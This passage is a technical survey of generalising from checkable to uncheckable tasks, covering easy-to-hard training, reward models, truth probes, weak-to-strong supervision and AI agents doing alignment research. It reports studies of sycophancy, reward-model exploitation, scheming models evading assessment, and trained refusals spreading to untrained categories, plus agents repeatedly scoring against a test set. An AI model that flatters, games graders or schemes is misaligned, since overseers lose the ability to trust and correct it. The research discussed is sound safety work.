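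Shared errors can make Liger rate the wrong source as most accurate. Suppose the robot's three sources are colour from its own camera, colour from an aerial photograph, and the shape rule. On far cells, the shape rule is always right, while the two colour sources are right 80% of the time and always agree with each other. Each colour source therefore agrees with shape on 80% of far cells, and the values of c are 1, 0.6 and 0.6. From these, the formula estimates an accuracy of 100% for both colour sources and 80% for the shape rule. Adding more colour-based sources would not help.

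A few trusted labels can catch this mistake, but the number needed depends on how the engineer divides the far range. Suppose the engineer separates brown cells from green ones and checks ten at random from each group. The checks have only a 2% chance of missing every passable patch of grass, but a 39% chance of missing every rock. If the engineer also separates flat cells from upright ones, one check in each of the four groups is enough. Very fine groups would again require too many checks, so it makes sense to start with groups where the proxies disagree or where a mistake would be most dangerous.

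### What each method needs

| Method | Needed in addition to near labels | Main assumption | Example that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual self-training | Unlabelled inputs from the bands between near and far | Each category changes only slightly from band to band | A brown rock appears in the first band |
| DivDis and D-BAT | Unlabelled far inputs and a way to choose between rules, usually a few far labels | The correct rule is among those the models learn | All the models misclassify green grass |
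| ACE | The same, plus a lower bound on how often the rules disagree | The bound is not too high | The engineer requires 50% disagreement when the true rate is 20% |
| Liger | Several proxies and groups of similar inputs | The proxies make their errors independently | Two colour sources outvote one shape source |

If someone can check even a few far inputs, training rules to disagree is usually the best place to start, because those checks provide evidence about the far range. Without far labels, the choice depends on what the engineer knows about the problem. Gradual self-training is reasonable when the inputs change smoothly in appearance, and combining proxies is reasonable when they measure different physical properties. The engineer cannot establish either condition from the near labels.

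None of these methods can separate deep mud from dry brown ground if the two look identical in all the available data. The robot then needs a new measurement that distinguishes them, or it must approach slowly enough to stop.

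## Training AI systems on tasks that people can check

AI developers can use a version of near-to-far learning by training a model on tasks that people can check and then giving it tasks that people can't. This approach depends on easy-to-hard generalisation. In 2024, two groups reported encouraging results with language models. Researchers have since found failures, some by measuring difficulty more finely and others by testing for specific mistakes.

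### How to measure difficulty

Difficulty has no agreed unit, so researchers have to choose how to measure it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tried seven measures on four collections of science, trivia and mathematics questions. Six were school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how much probability smaller models gave to the right answer as they trained on more and more data. Whichever measure was used, models did worse on harder questions, but the measures agreed poorly about which questions were hard.

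Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ignored human opinion and worked out difficulty from the models' own results. For each of six sets of questions, they collected the answers of more than 4,000 language models and fitted the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and assumes that

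Pr[correct answer] = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, an 88% chance when its ability is 2 higher, and a 12% chance when its ability is 2 lower. The fit finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the answers together.

The resulting difficulties were only weakly related to human ones. The strongest rank correlation was 0.56, with answer length on the MATH set of mathematics problems. On the same problems, the correlation with the number of reasoning steps was −0.08.

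The limit of the trusted range depends on what people can check, while the difficulty of generalising past it depends on the model. A college chemistry question may be too hard for most people to check but easy for a model whose training data contains the answer many times. An experiment that groups questions by school grade will put many such questions in its "hard" group, which may make easy-to-hard generalisation look easier than it would be on questions that are hard for both people and the model. If the experiment instead groups questions by their difficulty for the model, the "hard" group may include tasks such as counting, which people can check easily.

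### The encouraging results of 2024

Hase and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 2, an openly available language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They taught it from easy questions in three ways. They put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, or fine-tuned the model, which means training it further. They then tested it on hard questions only, and compared it with the same model taught from hard questions and with the model given no examples at all. Their measure was the *supervision gap recovered*:

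SGR = (easy − none) / (hard − none),

where each term is the accuracy on hard questions after that kind of teaching. If the model scores 50% with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, the SGR is 8/10, or 80%.

With examples in the prompt, the SGR was between 70% and 100% on all six human measures of difficulty. High-school science examples worked as well as college ones on college questions. A larger gap in difficulty reduced the benefit, but less than one might expect. On college questions, the SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

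Training on easy examples can even work better than training on hard ones, because people label easy examples more cheaply and accurately. When Hase and colleagues assumed that labelling a hard example cost twice as much as labelling an easy one, spending a fixed budget on easy examples usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. The same was true on the science questions when 10% of the labels for easy examples and 20% of those for hard examples were wrong.

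Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics, so it must have learned the physics already. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples draw out this knowledge, perhaps by encouraging the model to use an internal representation of what is true. Trivially simple questions in the same format gave different results, so the model was learning more than how to format an answer.

An SGR of 100% means only that easy labels worked as well as hard ones. If both leave the model at 60% accuracy on hard questions, it still gets 40% of them wrong. Hase and colleagues needed correct answers to score the model, so every hard question was one that somebody could answer. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific problems, and that the model may have seen some of the test questions before.

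### Training a grader instead

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues used the easy labels to train a *reward model*, which scores another model's answers. People often find it easier to check a solution than to write one, and the same may be true of language models.

The MATH dataset sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. Sun and colleagues trained reward models to grade the steps of solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, then used them on solutions at levels 4 and 5. They used no human labels for those harder levels. The reward model could pick the best of many attempts, or supply the reward for *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly. A model with 34 billion parameters reached 52.5% on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of the dataset, when the reward model picked from 1,024 attempts at each problem. A 7-billion-parameter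 model trained by reinforcement learning reached 34.0%.

Choosing from so many attempts requires a very accurate grader. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts, so that about ten of 1,024 attempts are correct. If the grader gives top marks to all the correct solutions and to 1% of the wrong ones, about ten wrong solutions will also get top marks. A grader that is 99% accurate on individual solutions may therefore pick a correct one only about half the time.

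### GENIES: does the grader follow instructions?

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, had already tested reward models on a much wider range of changes between training and test data. They built 69 pairs of datasets, with one dataset in each pair for training and the other for testing. Given an instruction and two responses, the reward model had to choose the response that followed the instruction better.

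In most of the pairs, the test data differed greatly from the training data, for example in subject, language or difficulty. LLaMA-30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, often still performed well. It chose the better response to 84% of American history questions after training on Python programming, and it scored 75% on visual puzzles much harder than the easy ones it was trained on.

The remaining pairs tested for particular mistakes. One instruction told the model to name an animal that barks, but not to answer in capitals, even though using capitals would earn it $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the answer in capitals. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for a wrong one.

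Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to favour responses typical of a helpful or agreeable person on the internet, rather than ones that followed the instruction. In ordinary training data, the same responses nearly always meet both criteria, so the labels can't show which criterion a model has learned. Changing the subject and difficulty didn't show this either, because helpful people also give good answers about history. The offer of $100 did distinguish the two criteria, because someone might well break a rule for the money.

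The reward models made mistakes similar to those of a much simpler method, which picks whichever response is more predictable according to a copy of the model without reward training. The reward models matched that method's choice on 70% of test examples and the correct choice on only 66%. Clymer and colleagues considered whether the reward models had learned predictability as a shortcut. If they had, they should have shared the most mistakes with the simpler method where predictability had worked best in training, but the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that features common in internet text are more prominent in the model, though they call their evidence for this weak.

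Larger models did better when only the subject or difficulty changed, but on average they did no better when the test targeted a particular mistake. A developer who tested only changes in subject or difficulty would have expected the problem to disappear as models got larger.

The 15 most difficult pairs form the GENIES benchmark. The best method tried, *Mass Mean Shift*, scores a response by comparing the model's activations with the average difference between good and bad training examples. It achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over the untrained model, while ordinary fine-tuning achieved about a twelfth. But Mass Mean Shift was close to or below chance on six of the 15 pairs, and fine-tuning scored higher, 94% to 86%, when the training and test examples came from the same source.

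These reward models only compared pairs of finished responses. Clymer and colleagues warn that good average accuracy would not be enough for training another model, which could learn to exploit the reward model's worst mistakes. People can also judge all the tasks in the study, so a reward model could do well on them by imitating human judgement.

### Later tests of easy-to-hard training

Kordi and colleagues divided each of their six sets of questions into ten equal groups, from the easiest for models to the hardest. They fine-tuned each of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and measured how its accuracy on the other nine changed.

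Training on one group of questions usually helped most on groups of similar difficulty, and it helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest group improved on nearby groups but did poorly from about the middle of the range upwards. When the difference was large, training sometimes made a model worse. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

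Kordi and colleagues present this as a challenge to both of the 2024 papers, but the experiments measured different things. Hase and colleagues asked whether easy examples worked as well as hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues asked whether training improved on the model they started with. The models Kordi and colleagues used had also already been through their developers' instruction training, so there may have been less knowledge left to draw out. On one set of school science questions, training on any group of questions made almost no difference to accuracy on the others. Easy examples can be nearly as good as hard ones even when neither helps much. The drops below the starting accuracy are harder to explain in these ways, and they give developers a reason to test at several levels of difficulty before relying on easy training data.

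The training method also seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on 802 simple instances of step-by-step procedures and tested them on more complex ones. Reinforcement learning helped most, and plain fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used, was the only one that didn't help. But the benefit was almost zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different form, so models can fail to generalise between tasks that require the same procedure.

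### The 2026 stress test: truth and more noticeable features

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argued that the usual test datasets are too convenient. In most of them, truth is the most noticeable difference between right and wrong answers, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. The researchers built datasets without these advantages and used them to test easy-to-hard training and methods that use no labels.

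They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters and looked for truth mainly with *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. To judge a claim, the software runs the model twice, once with "yes" added after the claim and once with "no". If φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the two sets of activations, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are their averages over the training examples, the claim's truth score is

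score = w · [(φ⁺ − μ⁺) − (φ⁻ − μ⁻)],

where w is the direction that training has to find. Subtracting the averages removes most of the difference that comes merely from the words "yes" and "no".

The easy-to-hard probe learned w from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and Canavan and colleagues then applied it to the hard task. The unsupervised probes used unlabelled examples of the hard task. One of them, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), looks for a direction that gives confident and opposite answers to the "yes" and "no" versions of each example. Many features besides truth have this property. For example, a professor in the prompt who agrees with a claim disagrees with its opposite, so a probe that tracks the professor's opinion satisfies CCS just as well.

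Canavan and colleagues tested this with school mathematics problems. Each had one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to identify the correct one. They then chose one of the two at random and gave it a misleading cue:

| Cue added to one solution | Typical fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor in the prompt gives the same answer | more than 10 points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | up to about 5 points |
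| Past or future tense instead of present | up to about 2 points |

Most methods fell within these ranges. The professor's answer tested for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with people in the conversation. Because Canavan and colleagues assigned the cues at random, a method that always agreed with the professor would have scored 50%. A method that normally scores 85% would fall 10 points if it followed the professor blindly on about 29% of problems and worked as usual on the rest.

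On another dataset, the methods often found the wrong property. Each item was a political statement with two uncorrelated labels, one for whether it was factually correct and one for whether it was left-wing or right-wing. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness. When it asked about factual correctness, the answers still matched leaning better for every method except those that combined many probes from *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. Similarly, on comments from a news site, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

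The easy-to-hard probe made this mistake even though its labels were correct. A likely reason is that comparisons of numbers have no political leaning, so labels on them cannot teach a probe to ignore political leaning. As with the robot's near cells, more labels of the same kind wouldn't have helped. The probe needed a few labelled statements for every combination of true or false and left-wing or right-wing.

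Easy-to-hard training had an advantage when dangerous examples were rare. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which ended by running malicious software. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no other method without correct labels had an AUC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe was not trained on those sequences, so the proportion of safe ones could not affect it. Its AUC was 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

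### Questions with no determinate answer

A useful truth score should also show when a question has no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with claims about political values, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, correct solutions would score high, incorrect ones low, and political claims in between.

They measured this with *relative confidence*, the share of the variation in all the scores that comes from variation among the mathematics scores:

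relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²],

where G stands for the mathematics scores, P for the political ones, and μ for the average of each. Suppose correct solutions score +1 and incorrect ones −1, in equal numbers. If every political claim scores 0, relative confidence is 100%. If half the political claims score +1 and half −1, it is 50%. Scores of +0.8 and −0.8 would give 61%.

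Every easy-to-hard or unsupervised method scored below 60%, including some with an AUC above 0.8 on the mathematics. In most cases, a user would therefore have seen similar confidence about a sum and about gun rights. (CCS had a different fault, because it separated mathematical claims from political ones instead of true claims from false ones.) A probe trained with correct labels for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for the political claims did much better, so the model contained the information needed to tell the two kinds of claim apart.

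Canavan and colleagues also tried combining easy labels with CCS, and averaging many probes. These approaches sometimes helped, but no method did well on all the challenges.

They call such failures *silent* because nothing in normal use would reveal them. A developer might use one of these methods to detect illegal behaviour that people would miss in an AI system. A probe that tracked politeness or political leaning instead would still return scores, as a working probe would, and the developer would have no correct labels to check them against. Testing the probe on standard mathematics questions wouldn't expose the fault either, because those questions lack the misleading feature.

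Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or methods in which a strong model learns from a weaker one, and they did not consider models that deliberately interfere with the probes. They describe some of the data as unrealistic, particularly the mixture of mathematics and politics. Most developers would choose a smaller leap than the one from comparing numbers to judging political statements. The models came from 2024 and had to judge each claim without reasoning step by step. The results are good evidence that these methods can find the wrong property, but weak evidence of how often today's largest models would do so after training on a wide range of easy tasks.

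### Research that nobody can grade

Some researchers hope to use AI systems to work out how to make later AI systems safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that success on the checkable parts of this research may not carry over to the rest. Bowkis and colleagues work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Their argument applies even if the AI researchers are not *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Its main steps are:

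1. Deciding whether a new AI system is safe involves tasks that have no clear test of success and on which people make consistent errors of judgement.
2. If developers train AI researchers on human ratings of such tasks, they reward work that convinces people, whether or not it is right.
3. Developers can't safely rely on trial and error to find the mistakes, because the first clear sign of one may come after they have released a dangerous system.
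4. They therefore need either better ways to grade the work or training on easier tasks that generalises to the hard ones.
5. Good results on the easier tasks don't establish that this generalisation has happened, because nobody can score the hard ones.

Combining evidence is a major example of the first step. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a system is scheming and reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, the probability is still one in three. The assessor can check every experiment and still not know which figure is closer to the truth. AI systems that do research could make this harder to judge, because copies of one model tend to share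 blind spots.

For the fifth step, Bowkis and colleagues consider training an AI system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design a good test. The labels accurately record what the tests found, but they are proxy labels because, if the tests don't measure honesty properly, a system can predict the results perfectly without learning what would measure it.

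The volume and length of the work also make checking harder. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, the limit of what METR's tests can measure reliably. When AI systems produce a lot of work this long, reviewers can't spend days on each piece and may have to approve some after a quick look.

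The best reply is that training on checkable tasks already improves work that no automatic checker can score. Bowkis and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a version of this view. They answer that current models do well at tasks such as writing because people can judge writing and developers have trained on those judgements.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides evidence against that explanation, at least for one small model. The paper trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone, with a program checking the answers. The table gives the model's scores before and after this training, along with those of a copy fine-tuned on written solutions.

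| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 25.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |

The chat score more than doubled without any chat training or ratings of chat answers during this stage. Some of the gain may come from the model learning to give complete, orderly answers, which an untrained model often fails to do.

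Training on mathematics with checked answers also has an advantage over training on human ratings. A convincing but wrong answer gets no reward, so training includes examples that distinguish being right from seeming right. The robot's near data lacked such examples, and including them gives some reason to expect better generalisation than from ratings alone.

I think the reply weakens the argument without defeating it. It shows that skills learned on checkable tasks can carry over to very different tasks, but people or other models can still judge chat answers. The dispute is about tasks where these judges make consistent mistakes, and chat scores can't measure performance on those tasks. The reply also assumes that a model that learns to be right where a program checks its answers will behave the same way where no program checks them.

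Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could train a system using only what non-experts can check and have experts grade the result. They could also ask a system to continue a finished research project that is too recent to be in its training data, then compare its conclusions with the known outcome. Either experiment would measure generalisation beyond what one group can reliably check, but not beyond what anyone can.

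### Models that behave differently outside the supervised tasks

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can improve on supervised tasks while getting worse on others that need the same skill. They gave small language models several competing habits, each of which was to answer questions from some categories and refuse those from others. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on some of the categories.

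In the simplest case, the two categories contained the same questions and differed only in a label at the start. Training on one category raised accuracy on that category from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the other fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the questions, but training had strengthened a pattern of behaviour that included refusing them. The reward could not reduce those refusals because they never occurred on the training tasks.

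A robot can correct its classifier when it reaches new ground, and an AI system can similarly be retrained on newer tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues tested this with questions labelled by year. Training on 2025 questions improved the answers for 2025, and further training on 2026 questions improved those for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. Each round favoured a habit that worked only up to the latest year in the training data.

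Barzdukas and colleagues built these habits in on purpose, used artificial labels and worked mostly with a 1-billion-parameter model. They present the results as proof that such failures are possible, but do not claim that ordinary training produces them.

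## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

When people can't check the answers to hard questions, developers can still label those questions and accept some mistakes. The labels then cover the whole input range, but they are proxy labels because they record what a fallible supervisor believes rather than what is true. A strong model trained on them will repeat the supervisor's mistakes if it learns to predict the supervisor. If it instead learns the task the supervisor was attempting, it may do better than the supervisor, a result researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation.

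### The original experiment

This is awkward to test with human supervisors, because scoring the result takes correct answers to questions that the supervisors got wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the person with a small language model:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels for half the examples.
2. This model, the supervisor or teacher, labelled the other half, making some mistakes.
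3. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
4. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In one of their image tests, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with 56.6% accuracy. One student had a ceiling of 74.9% and reached 64.2%, recovering 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, for a PGR of about 41.5%. Another had a ceiling of 63.7% and reached 60.7%, for a PGR of about 58%. A student can therefore have a higher PGR but lower accuracy than another, because PGR is relative to each student's own ceiling. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

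The main tests used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with up to ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. The table gives results for ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels.

| Task | Typical PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
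| Best move in a chess puzzle | near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | about 10%, almost never above 20% | little change |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the results were worst on the last task, which is the closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues improved these results by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the ratings, which added 10 to 20 points to the PGR. For chess, training models of intermediate size in turn, each labelling data for the next, also helped.

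### Giving weight to the student's own answers

On the language questions, the most effective change was an *auxiliary confidence loss*. It trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 20% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, so training pushes the student towards 80% instead of 20%. The software raises α from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student starts by following the supervisor. It also sets the rounding threshold so that half the student's answers in each batch round to 1, which assumes that true and false statements are about equally common.

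With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little or did some harm when the two models were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. It strengthens whatever the student already favours, right or wrong, as in the example where one brown rock led self-training to produce a classifier that used only colour.

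### Why a student can beat its teacher

One explanation is that the student already knows how to do the task from pre-training, so the labels need only indicate which task is wanted. Burns and colleagues found some support for this in the student's activations. A linear classifier trained on those activations with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy. Fine-tuning the student on weak labels first, even though some were wrong, raised this to 78%, not far below the 82% from fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels.

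The other explanation is that the supervisor's mistakes are harder to learn than the correct rule. If the supervisor labels the robot's far cells by colour, a student that uses colour matches every label, while a student that uses shape, the correct rule, matches only 80%. If a fifth of the labels are instead wrong at random, the student that uses shape still matches 80%, but the student that uses colour matches only about 68%.

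In artificial tests, Burns and colleagues found that students learned more from supervisors whose errors were hard to imitate. With real supervisors, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, but students still copied some, and copied more as training went on. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points to the performance gap recovered (PGR) on language questions, but finding that moment required correct labels.

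### A theorem on inherited mistakes

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, proved that plain fine-tuning has a limit. In their model, the student starts with a mixture of two ways of answering, such as a normal assistant's style and a pirate's. The teacher always uses the intended style but adds random errors with variance σ². Fine-tuning moves the student part of the way towards the teacher's answers, by an amount α between 0 and 1. If good answers vary naturally by τ², the expected squared error is at least

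α²(τ² + σ²) + (1 − α)² × error from using the wrong style.

A student with α near 1 copies the teacher's errors, and one with α near 0 keeps its old style.

The bound is lower between these extremes because the wrong-style term shrinks exponentially as α rises. Suppose σ² = 10, τ² = 0.1 and the student starts evenly split between two styles whose answers differ by a squared distance of 40. The bound is then about 10 at either extreme but about 0.03 at α = 0.05. The true error may be higher, but the theorem does not rule out a student much better than its teacher. The model also treats every question separately, so its student, unlike a real network, cannot average out random errors over similar questions. Averaging would not help with errors that follow a pattern.

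Somerstep and colleagues had Falcon-7B, a small model, answer questions like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on such answers, then asked it for words that rhyme with "instruct". The original GPT-3.5 had given "conduct" and "construct", but the fine-tuned version replied in pirate talk and gave no rhymes.

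Their remedy was to have the strong model rewrite the labels before training. They put several of the weak teacher's answers in its prompt as examples, and it then wrote a new answer to each training question. The rewritten film answer kept the pirate style and named Paul Newman. Under the theorem's assumptions, the bound on the remaining error falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. This relies on the examples sharing the intended style but not the same mistakes, which would not hold if the teacher always made the same mistake.

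### When the supervisor is out of its range

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, each supervisor labelled the same kind of data it was trained on. A human overseer is more likely to face unfamiliar cases. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested that situation by training supervisors on ordinary photographs and having them label photographs with 19 kinds of distortion. For 11 of the 19, the strong model trained on their labels did worse than its supervisor.

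Supervisors trained with different random seeds also varied more in accuracy on unfamiliar data. Jeon and colleagues used this variation in a method called RAVEN:

1. Train several weak supervisors and have each label the new data.
2. Train the student only on examples where they all agree.
3. Then use all the examples, with a weighted average of the supervisors' answers as the label.
4. Adjust the student and the weights in turn, so that supervisors whose answers fit the student's better count for more.

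The student trains first on the examples the supervisors agree on, because otherwise it would give the most weight to whichever supervisor happened to match its initial predictions. The table shows accuracy with three supervisors, averaged over ten runs.

| Images | One supervisor | Student of one supervisor | Student of an equal-weight ensemble | RAVEN student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
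| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 67.9% | 74.5% |

On the shifted images, RAVEN raised the average PGR from the equal-weight ensemble's 10.4% to 16.1%. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a 55% improvement, which is a relative gain, and about five sixths of the gap remained. On product reviews, RAVEN recovered between 54% and 86% of the gap, although that gap was only 4 to 9 points.

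RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, even though it had no correct labels to identify it. But it can't correct a mistake that all the supervisors make. If three supervisors use the colour rule, every brown rock counts as an agreed example and the student learns from it at the start. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that supervisors that differ only in their random seeds may not represent the variety among human experts.

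### Learning when to believe the teacher

A weak teacher may be right often enough to be useful if developers can tell which of its answers to keep. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a teacher's answer is correct from the teacher's internal activations at the end of the answer. They trained the network on the teacher's answers to questions with trusted labels. The teacher then answered unlabelled questions of the same format, and the student trained only on the answers with the highest predicted chance of being right.

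For multiple-choice questions, the network learned from MMLU and selected answers on five other collections. For chess, it learned from one part of a puzzle collection and selected from another. The table gives the accuracy of a student with 14 billion parameters and a teacher with 0.6 billion. All the methods used the same number of training examples.

| Student's training | Multiple choice | Chess puzzles |
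|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 38.1% |
| Labels the teacher was most confident in | 85.7% | 37.5% |
| Labels chosen by the trust function | 87.1% | 44.1% |
| Correct labels | 87.0% | 39.9% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured *recovery*, which starts from the untrained student's score rather than the teacher's. On the multiple-choice questions, the teacher scored 52.6% and the untrained student 79.4%, so PGR would be (79.4 − 52.6)/(87.0 − 52.6), or 78%, before any training. Recovery is zero at that point and reaches 101% with the trust function. It better measures what the labels contributed here, but recovery and PGR figures can't be compared directly.

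At chess, the student trained on the teacher's moves did better than one trained on correct labels, mostly because of which puzzles it trained on. The trust function favoured easier puzzles, and about 95% of the moves it kept matched the recorded solution. Some of the others were also good moves, since a puzzle can have more than one winning move. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the recorded ones, the student scored 43.6%, almost as high as before. Training on random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty helped smaller students but not this one, so the puzzles' easiness alone doesn't explain the gain.

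Each trained student then became the next one's teacher. The 14-billion-parameter model at the end of this chain solved 48.2% of puzzles. Results were weaker with another model family, OLMo2, whose 13-billion-parameter student reached 41.5% with the trust function and 54.5% with correct labels.

A trust function is a near-to-far classifier, trained on inputs with reliable labels and then applied to inputs without them. It worked on new questions in a familiar format, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. It may also fail to recognise a new kind of mistake. If the teacher's activations look the same when it is confidently wrong about a rock as when it is right about flat ground, the trust function will keep both labels.

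A few trusted labels from the new questions can check the filter. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used them to choose a cutoff. If a share r of n checked answers above a fixed cutoff are wrong, the true share is at most

r + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 3% wrong among 200 checked answers, the limit at 95% confidence is 11.7%. Among 500 it is 8.5%, low enough for a developer who will accept 10%. Trying many cutoffs and keeping the best weakens the guarantee, and it applies only to questions from the same source as the checked ones.

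### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, reported a much higher PGR, achieved by AI agents rather than people. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. The task was to pick the better of two chat replies. The final test included replies from the same datasets as the training data and from different ones.

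Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, wrote and ran the code, and shared results through a forum. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

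The comparison favours the agents in some ways. At eight hours a day for a week, the two people would have worked about 112 hours in total, and they were tuning known methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents could also submit predictions without limit and see the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods, so 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would do on fresh data.

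### How the agents' methods work

Wen and colleagues set out five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | PGR | Use of the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution | 0.93 | Favours labels that match a direction found in the student's activations |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Combines each label with the student's own opinion |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keeps the half that best fit the student's internal grouping of examples |
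| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Trains on the teacher's most confident half first, then on everything |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Softens labels on examples that the student makes little progress in learning |

The method that scored 0.93 begins with contrast-consistent search, comparing the student's activations before and after the two replies change places. The direction it finds doesn't indicate which end means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most of the teacher's labels. It trains the student mainly on examples where the direction and the teacher agree. Next it makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that raise

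fitness = average of [1 − |p − (1 − q)|] × |2p − 1|,

where p is the probability that the first reply is better, and q is the same probability after the replies swap places. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the fitness for that pair is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that simply prefers whichever reply comes first, with p = q = 0.9, gets 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The final answer combines 16 students trained with different seeds.

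The fitness score needs no labels but, like contrast-consistent search, it rewards any consistent preference, such as always choosing the longer reply. The method therefore works only if training on the teacher's labels has already led the student to judge quality rather than length.

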